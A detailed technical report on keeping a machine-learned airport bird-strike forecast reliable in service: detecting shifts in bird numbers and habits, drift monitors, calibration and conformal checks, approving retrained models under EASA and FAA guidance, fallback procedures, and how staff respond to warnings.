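The decline in North American bird numbers is slow enough that it would hardly affect a model trained on the past five years. In 2019 Kenneth Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that the continent had lost 2.9 billion birds, or 29 percent, since 1970. US weather radars recorded about 14 percent less biomass migrating on spring nights in 2017 than in 2007.

Disease can reduce bird numbers much faster. Avian flu killed about a third of Svalbard's barnacle geese in the winter of 2021–22, while they were on the Solway Firth between Scotland and England. A nearby airport would have had far fewer geese the next autumn in the same weather. By contrast, Canada geese that stay in the United States all year increased from about 0.5 million in 1980 to 3.8 million in 2013, and a model of night migration would have missed most of the added danger.

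#### Changed behaviour in the same weather

Spring migration in Europe and North America now comes about a week earlier than in the late 1950s, according to observatory records that Aleksi Lehikoinen and colleagues compiled. That averages only about half a day every five years. For a model that relies heavily on the date, a single unusually early spring is a bigger problem than this gradual shift.

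New food sources can quickly change birds' habits. White storks used to leave Portugal for Africa each winter, but many now stay and feed at landfills. The number wintering there rose from about 1,200 in 1995 to about 10,000 in 2008, or roughly 18 percent a year. At that rate, a five-year-old model would predict fewer than half the storks present. Nathalie Gilbert and colleagues tracked resident storks flying up to 48 kilometres to a landfill, so a new landfill well outside an airport could draw these heavy birds across the approach paths.

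A drop in bird numbers and a change in the birds' habits both change P(y | x), but they require different fixes. If there are a third fewer birds everywhere, the developer may be able to multiply the forecast by a constant. If the birds come on different nights or take different routes, the developer has to retrain the model.

### Checking the inputs

Operators can check a forecast's inputs before anyone acts on it. Detecting a change in the birds usually takes longer, because someone has to measure them.

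| Change | Range check | Score for unusual inputs | Comparison with later bird counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar upgrade | Yes, if it includes the software version | Probably | Yes, with a separate bird radar |
| Fewer or more birds | No | Only if recent bird counts are an input | Yes, but slowly |
| Earlier migration | No | Only if recent bird counts are an input | Yes, perhaps only after the season |
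| New landfill or wetland | No | No | Only if the radar covers the birds' new route |

#### Range checks

The simplest monitor compares each input with the limits of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the developer designed and tested the model. Before each forecast, the example tool would check conditions such as wind speed (at most 15 metres per second) and the radar's software version (the same as in training). If a check fails, the tool prints "no forecast".

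EASA considers such monitoring relatively simple for tables of numbers and much harder for images, which is another reason to prefer a few measured inputs to whole radar images. In its concept paper, EASA says the system should monitor the distribution of its inputs as well as their range. If the wind blew at 14 metres per second every night for a month, each night would pass a range check, even though the training data may contain only a few such nights.

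Separate limits also let through rare combinations, such as that same wind on a hot night in late May. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the boundary from the data instead, so that it matches the combinations that occur. Software can then check whether each new input falls inside it.

Neither kind of boundary can reveal a condition that nobody recorded. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that developers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. For example, the tool has no input for landfills, so limits on its inputs cannot reveal a new landfill.

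#### Unusual inputs

A second monitor gives each hour a score for how much it differs from the training data. For the bird tool, the software could put wind, temperature, date and recent bird counts on a common scale, then measure the distance to the ten most similar training hours. A large distance means that the training data include few hours with similar conditions.

A single large score is weak evidence of a shift. If the alarm went off for the most unusual 1 percent of hours, it would go off about 23 times a year without any shift, because the tool's ODD covers roughly 2,280 hours a year. The monitor therefore has to add up evidence over time.

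*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a betting game that many recent methods use to detect shifts. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that new scores are unusual. If there has been no shift, the bets are fair and the gambler cannot get steadily richer, so a growing fortune is evidence of a shift.

The monitor ranks each new score among the earlier ones and turns the rank into a number p between 0 and 1, with low values for unusual hours. A simple bet multiplies the gambler's money by

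1.5 − p

Without a shift, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average multiplier is 1. If the alarm goes off when the money reaches 100, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1 in 100 (Ville's inequality).

Suppose a radar upgrade makes the inputs look stranger, so that p now falls only between 0 and 0.6. The gambler's money would typically reach 100 after about 27 hours of data. But the same bet slowly loses money while nothing is wrong. After 100 ordinary hours, the gambler typically has about one hundredth of a unit left, and an upgrade at that point would take about 53 hours to detect. This weakness is serious for an airport because a shift may come years after the tool enters service, and *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* deals with it.

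This bet also responds only to a change in the average of p. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes the same limit in a standard method, the Simple Jumper, and adds bets that respond to other changes, such as values of p bunching at both ends of its range. Even a wider choice of bets can fail. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that a drastic change in the data can leave p evenly spread, so the gambler never wins anything.

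#### When a run of similar nights sets off the alarm

The limit on false alarms depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the data is equally probable. Bird data clearly don't meet this condition, because the data from three o'clock resemble the data from two o'clock, and several nights in a row may share one weather system.

This can cause a false alarm in the betting game. If p = 0.05 in each of eight hours on one odd but harmless night, the money grows by a factor of 1.45⁸, or nearly 20. A second such night takes the total past 380 and sets off the alarm, although nothing has changed permanently.

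Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, found the same problem in real forecasts. They used a monitor of this type on five forecasting streams to trigger updates to a small program that corrected the forecasts of frozen models. On artificial data that met the condition, the monitor gave an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On the real streams it gave alarms far too readily, and they traced the failure to the scores rather than to how they had built the monitor.

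*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) explains that such dependence can arise because forecasts that overlap in time share errors. If the bird tool issues a new 24-hour forecast every hour, an unexpected change in bird activity at midnight can cause errors in up to 24 forecasts, and a monitor that treats those errors as separate evidence counts the same change up to 24 times.

The airport could use one score per night instead of one per hour. The two odd nights would then multiply the gambler's money by only about 2.1, but the monitor would take longer to detect real shifts. Nights under the same weather system would still resemble each other, so the developer should replay several past years to see how often the monitor would have raised a false alarm.

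Even a correct alarm doesn't show how much accuracy has fallen. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 period, standard shift detectors flagged all eight tasks but gave almost no indication of which models would do worst. Reliance on a single input was a better guide. Across 16 tasks, the top input's share of total importance had a correlation of 0.85 with the severity of failure. The study didn't cover bird forecasts, but it suggests particular caution with a model that depends mainly on the date.

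### Comparing forecasts with the birds that came

The most direct check is to keep testing the forecasts' calibration against bird radar after the tool enters service. If bird density is high in 40 percent of the hours for which the model forecast a 25 percent chance of high density, the model is underestimating the risk.

The airport can also add up all the probabilities for a month to get the number of high-density hours that the forecasts imply, then compare it with the number the radar records. If the forecasts imply 60 in a month of heavy migration and the radar records 90, the forecasts were too low for that month.

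#### Is 90 instead of 60 an alarm?

If the hours were independent, and high density were unlikely in any one of them, the standard deviation would be roughly the square root of the expected number:

√60 ≈ 7.7 hours

(90 − 60) / 7.7 ≈ 3.9 standard deviations

Chance alone would produce a surplus that large in only about one such month in 5,000, so the model would almost certainly be wrong.

But dense hours come in nights. If high density always lasted for a whole eight-hour night, 60 hours would be 7.5 nights, and chance would act on the number of nights:

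√7.5 × 8 ≈ 21.9 hours

(90 − 60) / 21.9 ≈ 1.4 standard deviations

A well-calibrated model would have a surplus like this in about one such month in ten. Whether these 30 hours are overwhelming evidence that the forecast is unreliable or are unremarkable therefore depends on how closely the hours follow each other.

The true standard deviation probably lies between the two. It is √(60 × (1 + 7r)), where r is the correlation between hours of the same night. Weather systems can also make neighbouring nights alike, and the last row of the table accounts for this.

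| How the dense hours occur | Standard deviation | 90 hours is above expectation by |
|---|---|---|
| Independently (r = 0) | 7.7 hours | 3.9 standard deviations |
| Partly together (r = 0.5) | 16.4 hours | 1.8 |
| In whole nights (r = 1) | 21.9 hours | 1.4 |
| In whole pairs of nights | 31.0 hours | 1.0 |

#### Where to set the threshold

If an airport wrongly assumed that hours were independent and set its alarm at three standard deviations, the alarm would go off at 84 hours. If the birds come in whole nights, even a good model would set it off in about one such month in seven, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

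The correct three-deviation threshold for whole nights is 126 hours, but it would often miss a real change. If the true monthly average were now 90 hours, the count would reach 126 in only about one month in eleven. Waiting longer helps, but slowly. Even after a full year, a model whose forecasts implied 175 dense hours when 262 occurred would be off by only 2.3 standard deviations.

Two thresholds make more sense than one. A surplus of one standard deviation could trigger an investigation, which might be just a call to ask whether the radar's software has changed. A good model would trigger such a call in about one month in six, which is tolerable. Suspending the tool could require a surplus of three standard deviations, or a smaller one with a known cause. The example month would lead to a call but not a suspension.

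The developer should use past data to estimate how much the monthly error really varies, for instance by drawing whole weeks at random from the test years. The airport should fix the thresholds before the season starts, because it's tempting to explain away a bad month afterwards.

Monthly totals can also hide failures. If the forecasts imply 60 hours and 60 occur, but on different nights, the total matches even though the warnings are useless. The airport therefore needs to track the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the Brier score. It also needs a bird radar that stays the same throughout. If the airport has one for only a few weeks a year, it can consider the newer methods listed in *The Premise Is the Problem*. Some of these estimate a model's errors with a second model, and one sets limits on the error using a small number of true outcomes.

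### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a range around each forecast and, under certain conditions, guarantees how often the range will contain the true value. The developer takes 99 past nights that were not used in training, picks one hour from each and sorts the forecast errors for those hours by size. If the 90th smallest error is 25 birds per cubic kilometre, the tool extends the range 25 above and below each new forecast, so a forecast of 30 becomes a range of 5 to 55.

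If the new night is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so inside the range. This guarantee holds for any model, although a poor one will have very wide ranges.

The forecast's 90 percent range may become unreliable when new nights differ from the past nights used to set it. If the errors follow a bell curve and all become 50 percent larger, the range will contain the true value only about 73 percent of the time. The airport can watch for this by counting misses, the nights when the true value falls outside the range. It should expect about three misses in 30 nights normally, and about eight after such a shift. Like the monthly total, this count can be misleading, because a few unusual nights in a row can produce several misses.

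The guarantee also holds only on average. The 175 high-density hours make up less than 8 percent of the roughly 2,280 hours in the tool's ODD, so the forecast ranges could be wrong for every one of them and still be right more than 90 percent of the time overall. For safety, the developer should report coverage for high-density hours separately, although there are few of them to test it on.

Some newer versions widen the range after a miss and narrow it after a success, which can keep long-run coverage near 90 percent despite a shift. This is useful for planning but can hide a failing model, because coverage stays on target while the ranges become too wide to be useful. An airport using such a version should also set an alarm on the width of the range. The adjustment also changes the tool's behaviour in service, so the developer would have to explain to the authority why the tool still counts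 as frozen.

### Why strike counts can't measure the error

The number of bird strikes can be a misleading measure of the forecast's reliability, because people respond to its warnings in ways that change the number of strikes.

Suppose the tool gives a warning for 140 of the airport's 175 dense hours. Suppose also that those 175 hours would have one damaging strike a year without extra patrols, and that the patrols prevent half of the strikes in the hours with a warning.

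| Dense hours | Strikes a year without the tool | With the tool | Rate per 1,000 hours with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 with a warning | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 35 without a warning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.7 |

The hours with a warning now look only half as dangerous as those without one, although the birds are just as numerous. Anyone who used strikes to decide which warnings were right would count the tool's successes as false alarms. If an air force cancelled all flights after a warning, there would be no strikes in those hours, and every correct warning would look false.

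The mistake would become worse if a developer retrained the model on the new strike records. The model would learn that nights with a tailwind in October are fairly safe and would give fewer warnings. The airport would then send out fewer extra patrols, and the strikes would return.

A rise in strikes is also poor evidence that the forecast has become unreliable, because an airport that averages four damaging strikes a year will have eight or more about once in 20 years by chance alone.

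Bird density is a better measure because patrols have little effect on birds several hundred metres up. Near the ground, where patrols do scare birds away, the airport should record when each patrol went out and compare the forecast with radar counts from just before it. The airport could also continue the trial's random assignment by giving a small share of "high" nights only the usual patrols, to show what happens when nobody acts on the warning.

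### Who has to act on an alarm

An alarm is useful only if someone has to respond to it. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 divides the monitoring between two organisations. The organisation using the system monitors the safety of its own operations as part of its safety management. The applicant, usually the developer, uses data from daily operation to look for drift and other departures from expected behaviour. The division of tasks below is an inference from applying this arrangement to the example airport.

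| Who | Task after an alarm |
|---|---|
| Wildlife duty manager | Stop relying on the label and follow the fallback procedure |
| Airport's safety manager | Record the alarm, tell other users and decide when the tool can return |
| Developer | Find the cause and propose a correction |
| Radar and weather services | Confirm whether they have changed equipment, software or data |
| Aviation authority | Review any correction that needs its approval |

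The radar and weather services could prevent many alarms by announcing upgrades in advance. The airport should require this in its contracts, because otherwise it may learn of a new radar version only after a month of odd forecasts.

#### What the drafts require

The concept paper asks the applicant to define the metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods before the system enters service. It also asks that the system indicate its confidence in each output and monitor its inputs, outputs and confidence. EASA has an established approach to such thresholds only for aircraft and writes that other areas still need specific guidance, so it gives airports no numerical threshold to use.

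Recording should start automatically, no later than when the system starts operating. The records must be detailed enough to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs around a deviation, and to show its time, nature and severity. They must also show longer-term trends and allow investigators to reconstruct the events before an accident. A separate recorder can make these records.

For the bird tool, each record should contain the input values, the versions of the model and its data sources, the time of issue, the probability, the label, the results of the input checks, what staff did and the bird density that the radar later measured. The time of issue is needed because a tool that runs every hour produces up to 24 forecasts for the same hour. This produces about 210,000 labels a year, which any office computer can store.

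The specifications proposed in NPA 2025-07 take a similar approach. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. All this is still guidance or a proposal, but a binding rule already exists for control towers. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, an air traffic service provider that changes its system must include in its safety assessment the monitoring criteria that will show whether the service stays safe.

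*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), which draws on existing standards and interviews with experts, finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. An authority can still ask applicants how they will detect and manage drift, declining performance, misuse and cyber threats once the system is in use, as EASA suggests in its September 2026 paper.

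### Approving a retrained model

When the developer finds a lasting shift, the usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data. How the new version is approved depends on whether the model learns before or during use.

If the model is what the FAA calls "learned" AI, the developer can train an update on data collected in service, but every new version has to go through safety assurance before use, which limits how often updates can come. For aircraft, the FAA would handle monitoring under the same continued operational safety programme that covers conventional systems, including cases where conditions have changed beyond those the developer originally considered.

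A "learning" model may change every night, so nobody can assess each version, and the safety case has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA thinks such systems may need new rules, which could include active monitoring or repeated certification.

The example tool receives new weather and radar data every hour, but that doesn't make it a learning system, because its learned numbers stay the same. It would be a learning system if it adjusted those numbers each morning to fit the previous night's birds, or moved its own cut-off for "high" after each miss. If a person changes the cut-off once, the model is still a learned model rather than a learning system, but the airport should treat the change as a new version because staff will get different warnings.

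A model that learned every night could adapt to a new wetland within weeks, while a frozen one might be wrong until the next update. But if the radar counted rain as birds for a week, the nightly model could learn that error just as quickly, and the FAA warns that such systems may learn inaccurate information and become less safe. EASA's proposal rules them out for now. According to Halldale, EASA does not permit continuous learning during operations "in certified environments" and expects developers to train offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process. A wildlife office may not count as a certified environment, but an authority would probably still prefer a frozen model.

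#### Which evidence can the developer reuse?

EASA's concept paper lists which parts of learning assurance apply again after four kinds of change.

| Change | Possible case for the bird tool | Main work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Same function at another airport | ODD limits, data collection and labelling, training and testing |
| Application | Forecasts for controllers instead of wildlife staff | Nearly everything, including the requirements |
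| Development environment | New training software | Training and testing, but no new data collection |
| Computer platform | New server | Conversion and tests of the operational software |

The examples in the middle column are inferences. Retraining on newer data for the same airport is not among the four, but it most closely matches a new installation, because the function stays the same under changed conditions. The developer could keep the training plan but would have to check the new data and test the retrained model.

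A test of a new version should compare it with the old one hour by hour, using a year of data that neither version trained on, because versions with the same overall score can miss different nights. Each could catch 53 of 66 busy nights, for example, even though the new one misses eight that the old one caught and catches eight that the old one missed. The developer should find out what the eight newly missed nights have in common before the airport switches.

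The hardest case is a shift that makes the old data unusable. After a radar replacement, the airport would have only about 22 busy nights of data from the new radar's first year. If the retrained model caught 80 percent of them, its true hit rate could be from about 63 to 97 percent, and the developer would also need some of those nights for training, leaving fewer for testing. Running the old and new radars side by side for a season would let the developer convert the old counts to the new scale and keep using them. If the old radar is already gone, the airport may have to return to a shadow trial and rely on its usual patrols until enough busy nights have passed.

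## What should people do when the forecast fails or is missing?

Staff may have no usable bird forecast because a data feed has stopped, conditions are outside the range the developer tested, or the airport has suspended the tool after an alarm. They then need to know what to use instead, who decides, and when they can start using the forecast again. No aviation rule sets out a fallback for bird forecasts, so the sequence below is a proposal for the example airport.

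### A fallback sequence for the example airport

The proposal assumes that the airport uses the tool only to add patrols, so the usual patrols and pilot reports continue at every step. The proposal also assumes that the airport has its own bird radar, separate from the weather radar that feeds the tool.

| Information in use | When staff use it | Who decides | Message to patrols and tower | When the forecast returns |
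|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned forecast | It is in date and its inputs passed every check | Wildlife duty manager | "High 22:00 to 02:00, issued 18:00, expires 19:30" | Already in use |
| Live bird radar | The forecast has expired, failed a check or been suspended | Wildlife duty manager, or the safety manager for a suspension | "No bird forecast since 21:40. Using bird radar" | After three good forecasts in a row, or after a suspension, when the safety manager agrees |
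| Seasonal average | The bird radar is down too, or the shift starts hours from now | Wildlife duty manager | "No forecast or bird radar. About one night in seven is busy at this date" | Same conditions, with the bird radar used first if it recovers sooner |
| Usual patrols and pilot reports only | No average exists for the season, or a local change has made it misleading | Wildlife duty manager, who informs the safety manager | "No bird information except patrols and pilot reports" | Same conditions |

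Waiting for three good forecasts keeps staff from switching back and forth all night when the feed is unreliable. A suspension needs a person's decision because a model that has become inaccurate can still pass every input check.

For the next hour, the bird radar is probably better than the forecast, since repeating the radar's latest reading beat the machine-learned forecast in the earlier comparison. A manager who plans the night shift at noon has to use the seasonal average instead.

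That average is a weak substitute for a forecast. Van Gasteren and colleagues found bird densities high enough for flight restrictions on about one October night in ten at De Bilt and one in seven at Wideumont. A program that relied on the average and printed "high" only when such a night was more likely than not would print "normal" all month at both sites. The airport should show the average as a probability and use it to decide how many staff to keep on call in the peak weeks.

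### Rules for missing and old output

The most important rule is that a missing forecast must never appear as "normal". If the software stores a missing bird count as zero, for example, the model treats the sky as free of birds and produces a reassuring label.

The US Air Force's Avian Hazard Advisory System (AHAS) handles gaps in radar coverage well. In July 2025 it removed 50 areas that were more than 150 miles from the nearest weather radar, according to a notice on its home page. Some distant route segments remain to keep the routes complete, but they have no data, so nobody can mistake them for low-risk areas.

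AHAS handles radar outages less clearly. It replaces missing data with a five-year average but labels the risk "low", "moderate" or "severe", just as it does for a current measurement. Only the column headed "BASED ON" shows which was used. In DVIDS's *A Field Guide to Airfield Birds of North America*, an article from the US military's media service, an imaginary crew that has just hit a bird protests that the risk "was low". A crew could more easily avoid that mistake if a level taken from the average had a different name or colour.

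#### Expiry times

Every forecast needs an expiry time. At the example airport this could be 90 minutes after issue, since the tool runs every hour and one late run shouldn't blank the screen. The display itself has to check whether the forecast has expired, because a crashed server can't send a "no forecast" message.

The software should calculate the age of the radar data from the time of measurement. A faulty feed may keep sending the same file, and each copy would look new if the software recorded only its arrival time.

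Expiry should affect the two labels differently. If a "high" forecast expires at 19:30, the manager can keep the extra staff who are already coming in, because the worst result is an unnecessary patrol. An expired "normal" forecast has no further use.

#### Separate sources

A fallback is little help if it fails at the same time as the forecast. The bird radar measures birds independently of the weather radar, but data from both may reach the wildlife office through the same network and appear on the same screen. The duty manager therefore needs the usual patrol roster on paper and a radio link to the tower.

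The seasonal average is still available during an outage because it comes from stored data. But those data come from the same weather radar, so the average can contain some of the same errors. According to AHAS, wind farms in an area can increase its displayed risk, so AHAS cuts them out of its areas. If nobody had noticed such an error for years, it would be in the average too.

#### Practice

Real outages give staff very little practice. If the tool is down for 1 percent of the roughly 2,280 hours a year in its operational design domain, staff will be without it for about 23 hours. Fewer than two of those hours would have high bird density, so a duty manager could work for years without losing the forecast on a night with many birds.

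Practice may also make people better at noticing failures. In a flight simulation that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 1996, people watched an automated engine monitor while doing other tasks, and at first they missed many of its failures. After monitoring the engine themselves for ten minutes, they detected significantly more of the later failures. The airport could switch the forecast off for one shift a month and record how long staff take to notice, send the message and start using the bird radar.

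### Should staff assume the worst?

An airport can't usefully treat missing forecasts as "high" for hours outside the tool's domain, even as a precaution. Those hours make up three-quarters of the year, so the label would be on most of the time and would soon become meaningless.

If the airport added patrols during all 23 hours of outages within the domain, about 21 of those hours would be unnecessary. If dense hours have one damaging strike a year and extra patrols prevent half of the strikes, as assumed earlier, the added patrols would prevent one damaging strike about every 200 years. The benefit and the extra work are both tiny, so a manager could reasonably choose to add the patrols or not.

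Holding departures is much harder to justify. At the airport's average traffic, about 260 aircraft would take off in those 23 hours, although the real number would be lower because the outages are at night. Controllers also wouldn't know when to release the aircraft, because they can't watch for the risk to pass as they can when radar shows a flock crossing the departure path.

A needless go-around could add danger as well as cost. An aircraft that lands normally passes once through the low heights where most birds fly, but one that breaks off its approach near the ground descends, climbs at high thrust and descends again, passing through many of those heights three times. A missing forecast gives no information about where the birds are, so it is never a good reason for a go-around.

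The better default is the ordinary procedure, with extra staff on call in the peak migration weeks. The one exception should be when the forecast fails while the latest measurements show heavy migration. The duty manager should then assume that the birds are still there until the bird radar or a patrol shows otherwise, because busy periods at this airport last about eight hours.

### How air forces respond to a bird warning

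Military procedures are an example of a complete response. Van Gasteren and colleagues describe how the Belgian service issues a BIRDTAM warning using a weather radar that measures bird density in layers 200 metres thick. The densest layer sets the warning's level, and the highest layer at level 5 or above sets its upper height. On the evening of 11 October 2015, for example, pilots could not fly below 2.6 kilometres in the affected Belgian airspace.

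A pilot can then fly above the birds, go somewhere else or wait. At levels 5 and 6, Belgium restricts flights by jets and other fixed-wing aircraft, while the Netherlands only warns pilots. Helicopter crews get advice, mainly to slow down.

Speed of delivery matters too. Before the 1990s, air forces sent the warnings by telex, and most did not reach pilots in time. Faxed maps began to improve this in the 1990s.

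US bases use a system with three levels. Little Rock Air Force Base (2025), in its instruction on bird strikes, gives these responses:

| Bird watch condition | Meaning | Take-offs and landings | Low-level routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low potential for strikes | Normal | Normal |
| Moderate | Birds near the active runway or another stated place | First take-offs and final landings only, on paths that avoid the birds | At least 1,000 feet above the ground |
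| Severe | Birds on or just above the active runway or another stated place | None, unless there is a greater emergency | At least 1,500 feet above the ground |

The levels for low-level routes come from AHAS, and crews use the minimum safe altitude if it is higher. At the airfield, the control tower and the airfield management office can declare, raise or lower a condition using ground observations, pilot reports or radar. Biologists and pilots can recommend a change, but only the commanders of the flying groups can waive a restriction. The base announces the condition in its recorded airfield information, on a status board and by radio. Whenever the condition rises to severe, staff must also inspect the airfield.

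The base has a seasonal precaution that works without live data. In April and May, and from September to November, commanders are to consider avoiding take-offs and landings within an hour of sunrise or sunset. Crews also stay at least 1,000 feet above the Arkansas River. This is a good use of a seasonal average because it doesn't require predicting which nights will be risky.

The example airport could copy the fixed responses and the named decision-makers, but not the flying bans. A military commander can cancel a training flight with little disruption, whereas an airline has passengers waiting. Transport Canada's *Chapter 9 — Solutions — Air Traffic Service Providers* describes a civil version, where controllers offer pilots options such as a later take-off, another runway, a different route or height, or a lower speed.

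### Controllers and bird warnings in a simulator

The German Aerospace Center tested how such warnings would fit into a control tower. Ten controllers handled ordinary airliners and 15 air taxis an hour in a simulator with a full view of Hamburg airport. None of them normally worked at Hamburg, and they came from Germany, Austria and Poland (Metz and de Cuba, 2025, *The Missing Piece*).

Each controller completed three one-hour runs. The first had no birds. In the second, the airport's wildlife unit reported birds by voice. In the third, the birds also appeared on the controllers' traffic display, each as a dot with a cone showing where it could be in the next 30 seconds. A wider cone meant a less certain prediction, and the colour showed how severe a strike would be. In both runs with birds, four airliners and four air taxis were due to encounter them.

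| Measure | Spoken reports, compared with no birds | Birds on the display, compared with no birds |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | About the same | 7 percent lower |
| Awareness of the traffic situation | About the same | 3 percent higher |
| Aircraft handled | 5 percent more | 8 percent more |
| Taxi time before take-off | 23 percent longer | 15 percent longer |

The controllers rated their workload between "relaxed" and "comfortable" on a five-point scale in all three runs. Departures delayed because of birds waited 67 seconds on average. All ten controllers found the cones intuitive, and they considered a bird's height the most useful extra detail.

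None of the differences in the table was statistically significant, so the data don't support the "reduced workload" and "increased throughput" that Metz and de Cuba's conference slides list as results. Every controller did the runs in the same order, with further practice between the first and second, so any improvement may have come from growing familiarity with Hamburg. The experiment is reasonable evidence that controllers can cope with bird warnings for an hour, but not that the warnings make their work easier.

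The researchers also assumed a working prediction system, and no run tested what controllers do when the display freezes or shows a wrong track. A later trial should include both failures. The prediction model is still in development, with a target of five minutes' notice.

The controllers' views on responsibility are useful for any bird forecast. Eight of the ten preferred to tell airline pilots about the risk and let them decide whether to delay take-off or change the climb. The controllers also wanted reliable information and enough filtering to keep the display uncluttered. The researchers concluded that controllers would need legal protection in case a strike happened anyway. Without it, a controller might pass on every warning, however doubtful, to avoid blame.

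### Ignoring warnings and trusting them too much

In the validation example, the tool gave 569 warnings a year, and 140 were right. People who get that many false alarms may stop responding to some of them. James Bliss and colleagues found in a 1995 laboratory study that about nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If wildlife staff did the same, they would act on about one warning in four. Because they couldn't tell which warnings were right, the share of dense hours with an extra patrol would fall from 80 percent to about 20 percent.

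Organisations can respond to false alarms in dangerous ways too. At Guam, the FAA had restricted a system that warns controllers about aircraft flying too low, because it gave too many nuisance alarms. In 1997 Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill short of the runway there, and 228 people died. US investigators named the restriction as a contributing factor.

But frequent false alarms don't always make people ignore real ones. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that warned US controllers of aircraft getting too close to each other. About 45 percent were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alerts showed no sign of ignoring true ones or reacting to them more slowly. The controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, because they could see the aircraft on radar. Wildlife staff can't see migrating birds in the dark, so the laboratory result is probably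 the better guide for them unless they have a bird radar.

People can also trust a tool so much that they stop looking. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. Wildlife staff could make the same mistake when a forecast is labeled "normal", because there would seem to be nothing to look for, although the study tested students in a laboratory.

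Both problems are reasons to keep the usual patrols and to check the bird radar before sending out extra ones. The airport should also record the share of warnings that staff act on. If that share falls steadily during the autumn, the manager should raise the threshold for warnings or find out why staff no longer believe them, since telling staff to pay more attention is unlikely to work for long.

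### What users need to know

Staff can judge a forecast sensibly only if they know how often it is wrong and what it leaves out. The duty manager's screen could show the following:

| What the manager needs | What the screen could show |
|---|---|
| Confidence | "High: about one in four of these hours turns out to be busy" |
| Limits | "Night migration from 150 to 2,000 metres. Does not cover birds near the runway" |
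| Reason | "Tailwind tonight after three nights of headwind" |
| Age | "Issued 18:00, expires 19:30" |
| Authority | "Anyone on shift may request a patrol. Do not cancel a usual patrol because of this forecast" |

The last row makes it easy to overrule the tool toward caution. The duty manager can also decline an extra patrol after a "high" label, for instance when the bird radar shows an empty sky, but should record the reason. A tower controller needs much less information. A pilot can use "Large flock crossing the final approach at 800 feet", but not a one-in-four chance of many birds somewhere in the area.

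Training should cover the same points with real examples, including nights when the tool was wrong and nights when a strike followed a correct "normal" label. A single gull near the runway can cause a strike without affecting the density of migrants above it.

#### The dispute over black boxes

Two pilots' organisations, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the international federation IFALPA, object to "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or trace. Their *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* calls such systems unsuitable for aircraft, safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance. The organisations want an AI system to give pilots options rather than a fixed answer, and to show how it selected them and how confident it is. They also say pilots must be able to override any automation that acts on the output.

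They argue that a pilot who remains accountable for a decision needs enough understanding and control to make it. They also warn that an AI system may stop answering at the limits of its design domain, or output a fabricated answer with no warning to the user. An explicit "no forecast" message would deal with the first problem, and input checks would reduce the second.

EASA is more flexible, writing in its September 2026 paper that the level of explanation "should be fit for the safety and operational context". In Halldale's account of the planned rules, EASA says explanations should help operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely. EASA's concept paper accordingly separates explanations for users from those for developers and for analysis after operations.

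EASA's approach is more practical for a bird forecast. An engineer can print every decision tree in a boosted-tree model, but a duty manager would learn nothing from thousands of them. Crews rely on weather forecasts whose calculations they can't follow, because those forecasts have a long record of accuracy. If a bird forecast lacks a comparable record, a well-written explanation on the screen can't replace it.

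Explanations can make over-reliance worse. In experiments with text-based tasks, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A reason such as "tailwind after three nights of headwind" sounds equally convincing on a night when the birds don't come. The airport should therefore test whether the displayed reasons help staff spot wrong forecasts, and remove the reasons if they don't.

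The pilots' organisations have a stronger case when they ask that investigators be able to reconstruct what a person saw at any given time. The records kept for monitoring would allow this with any type of model, as long as they include every screen message, even "no forecast". After a bird strike, investigators could then tell whether the duty manager had seen "normal", an expired forecast or nothing.
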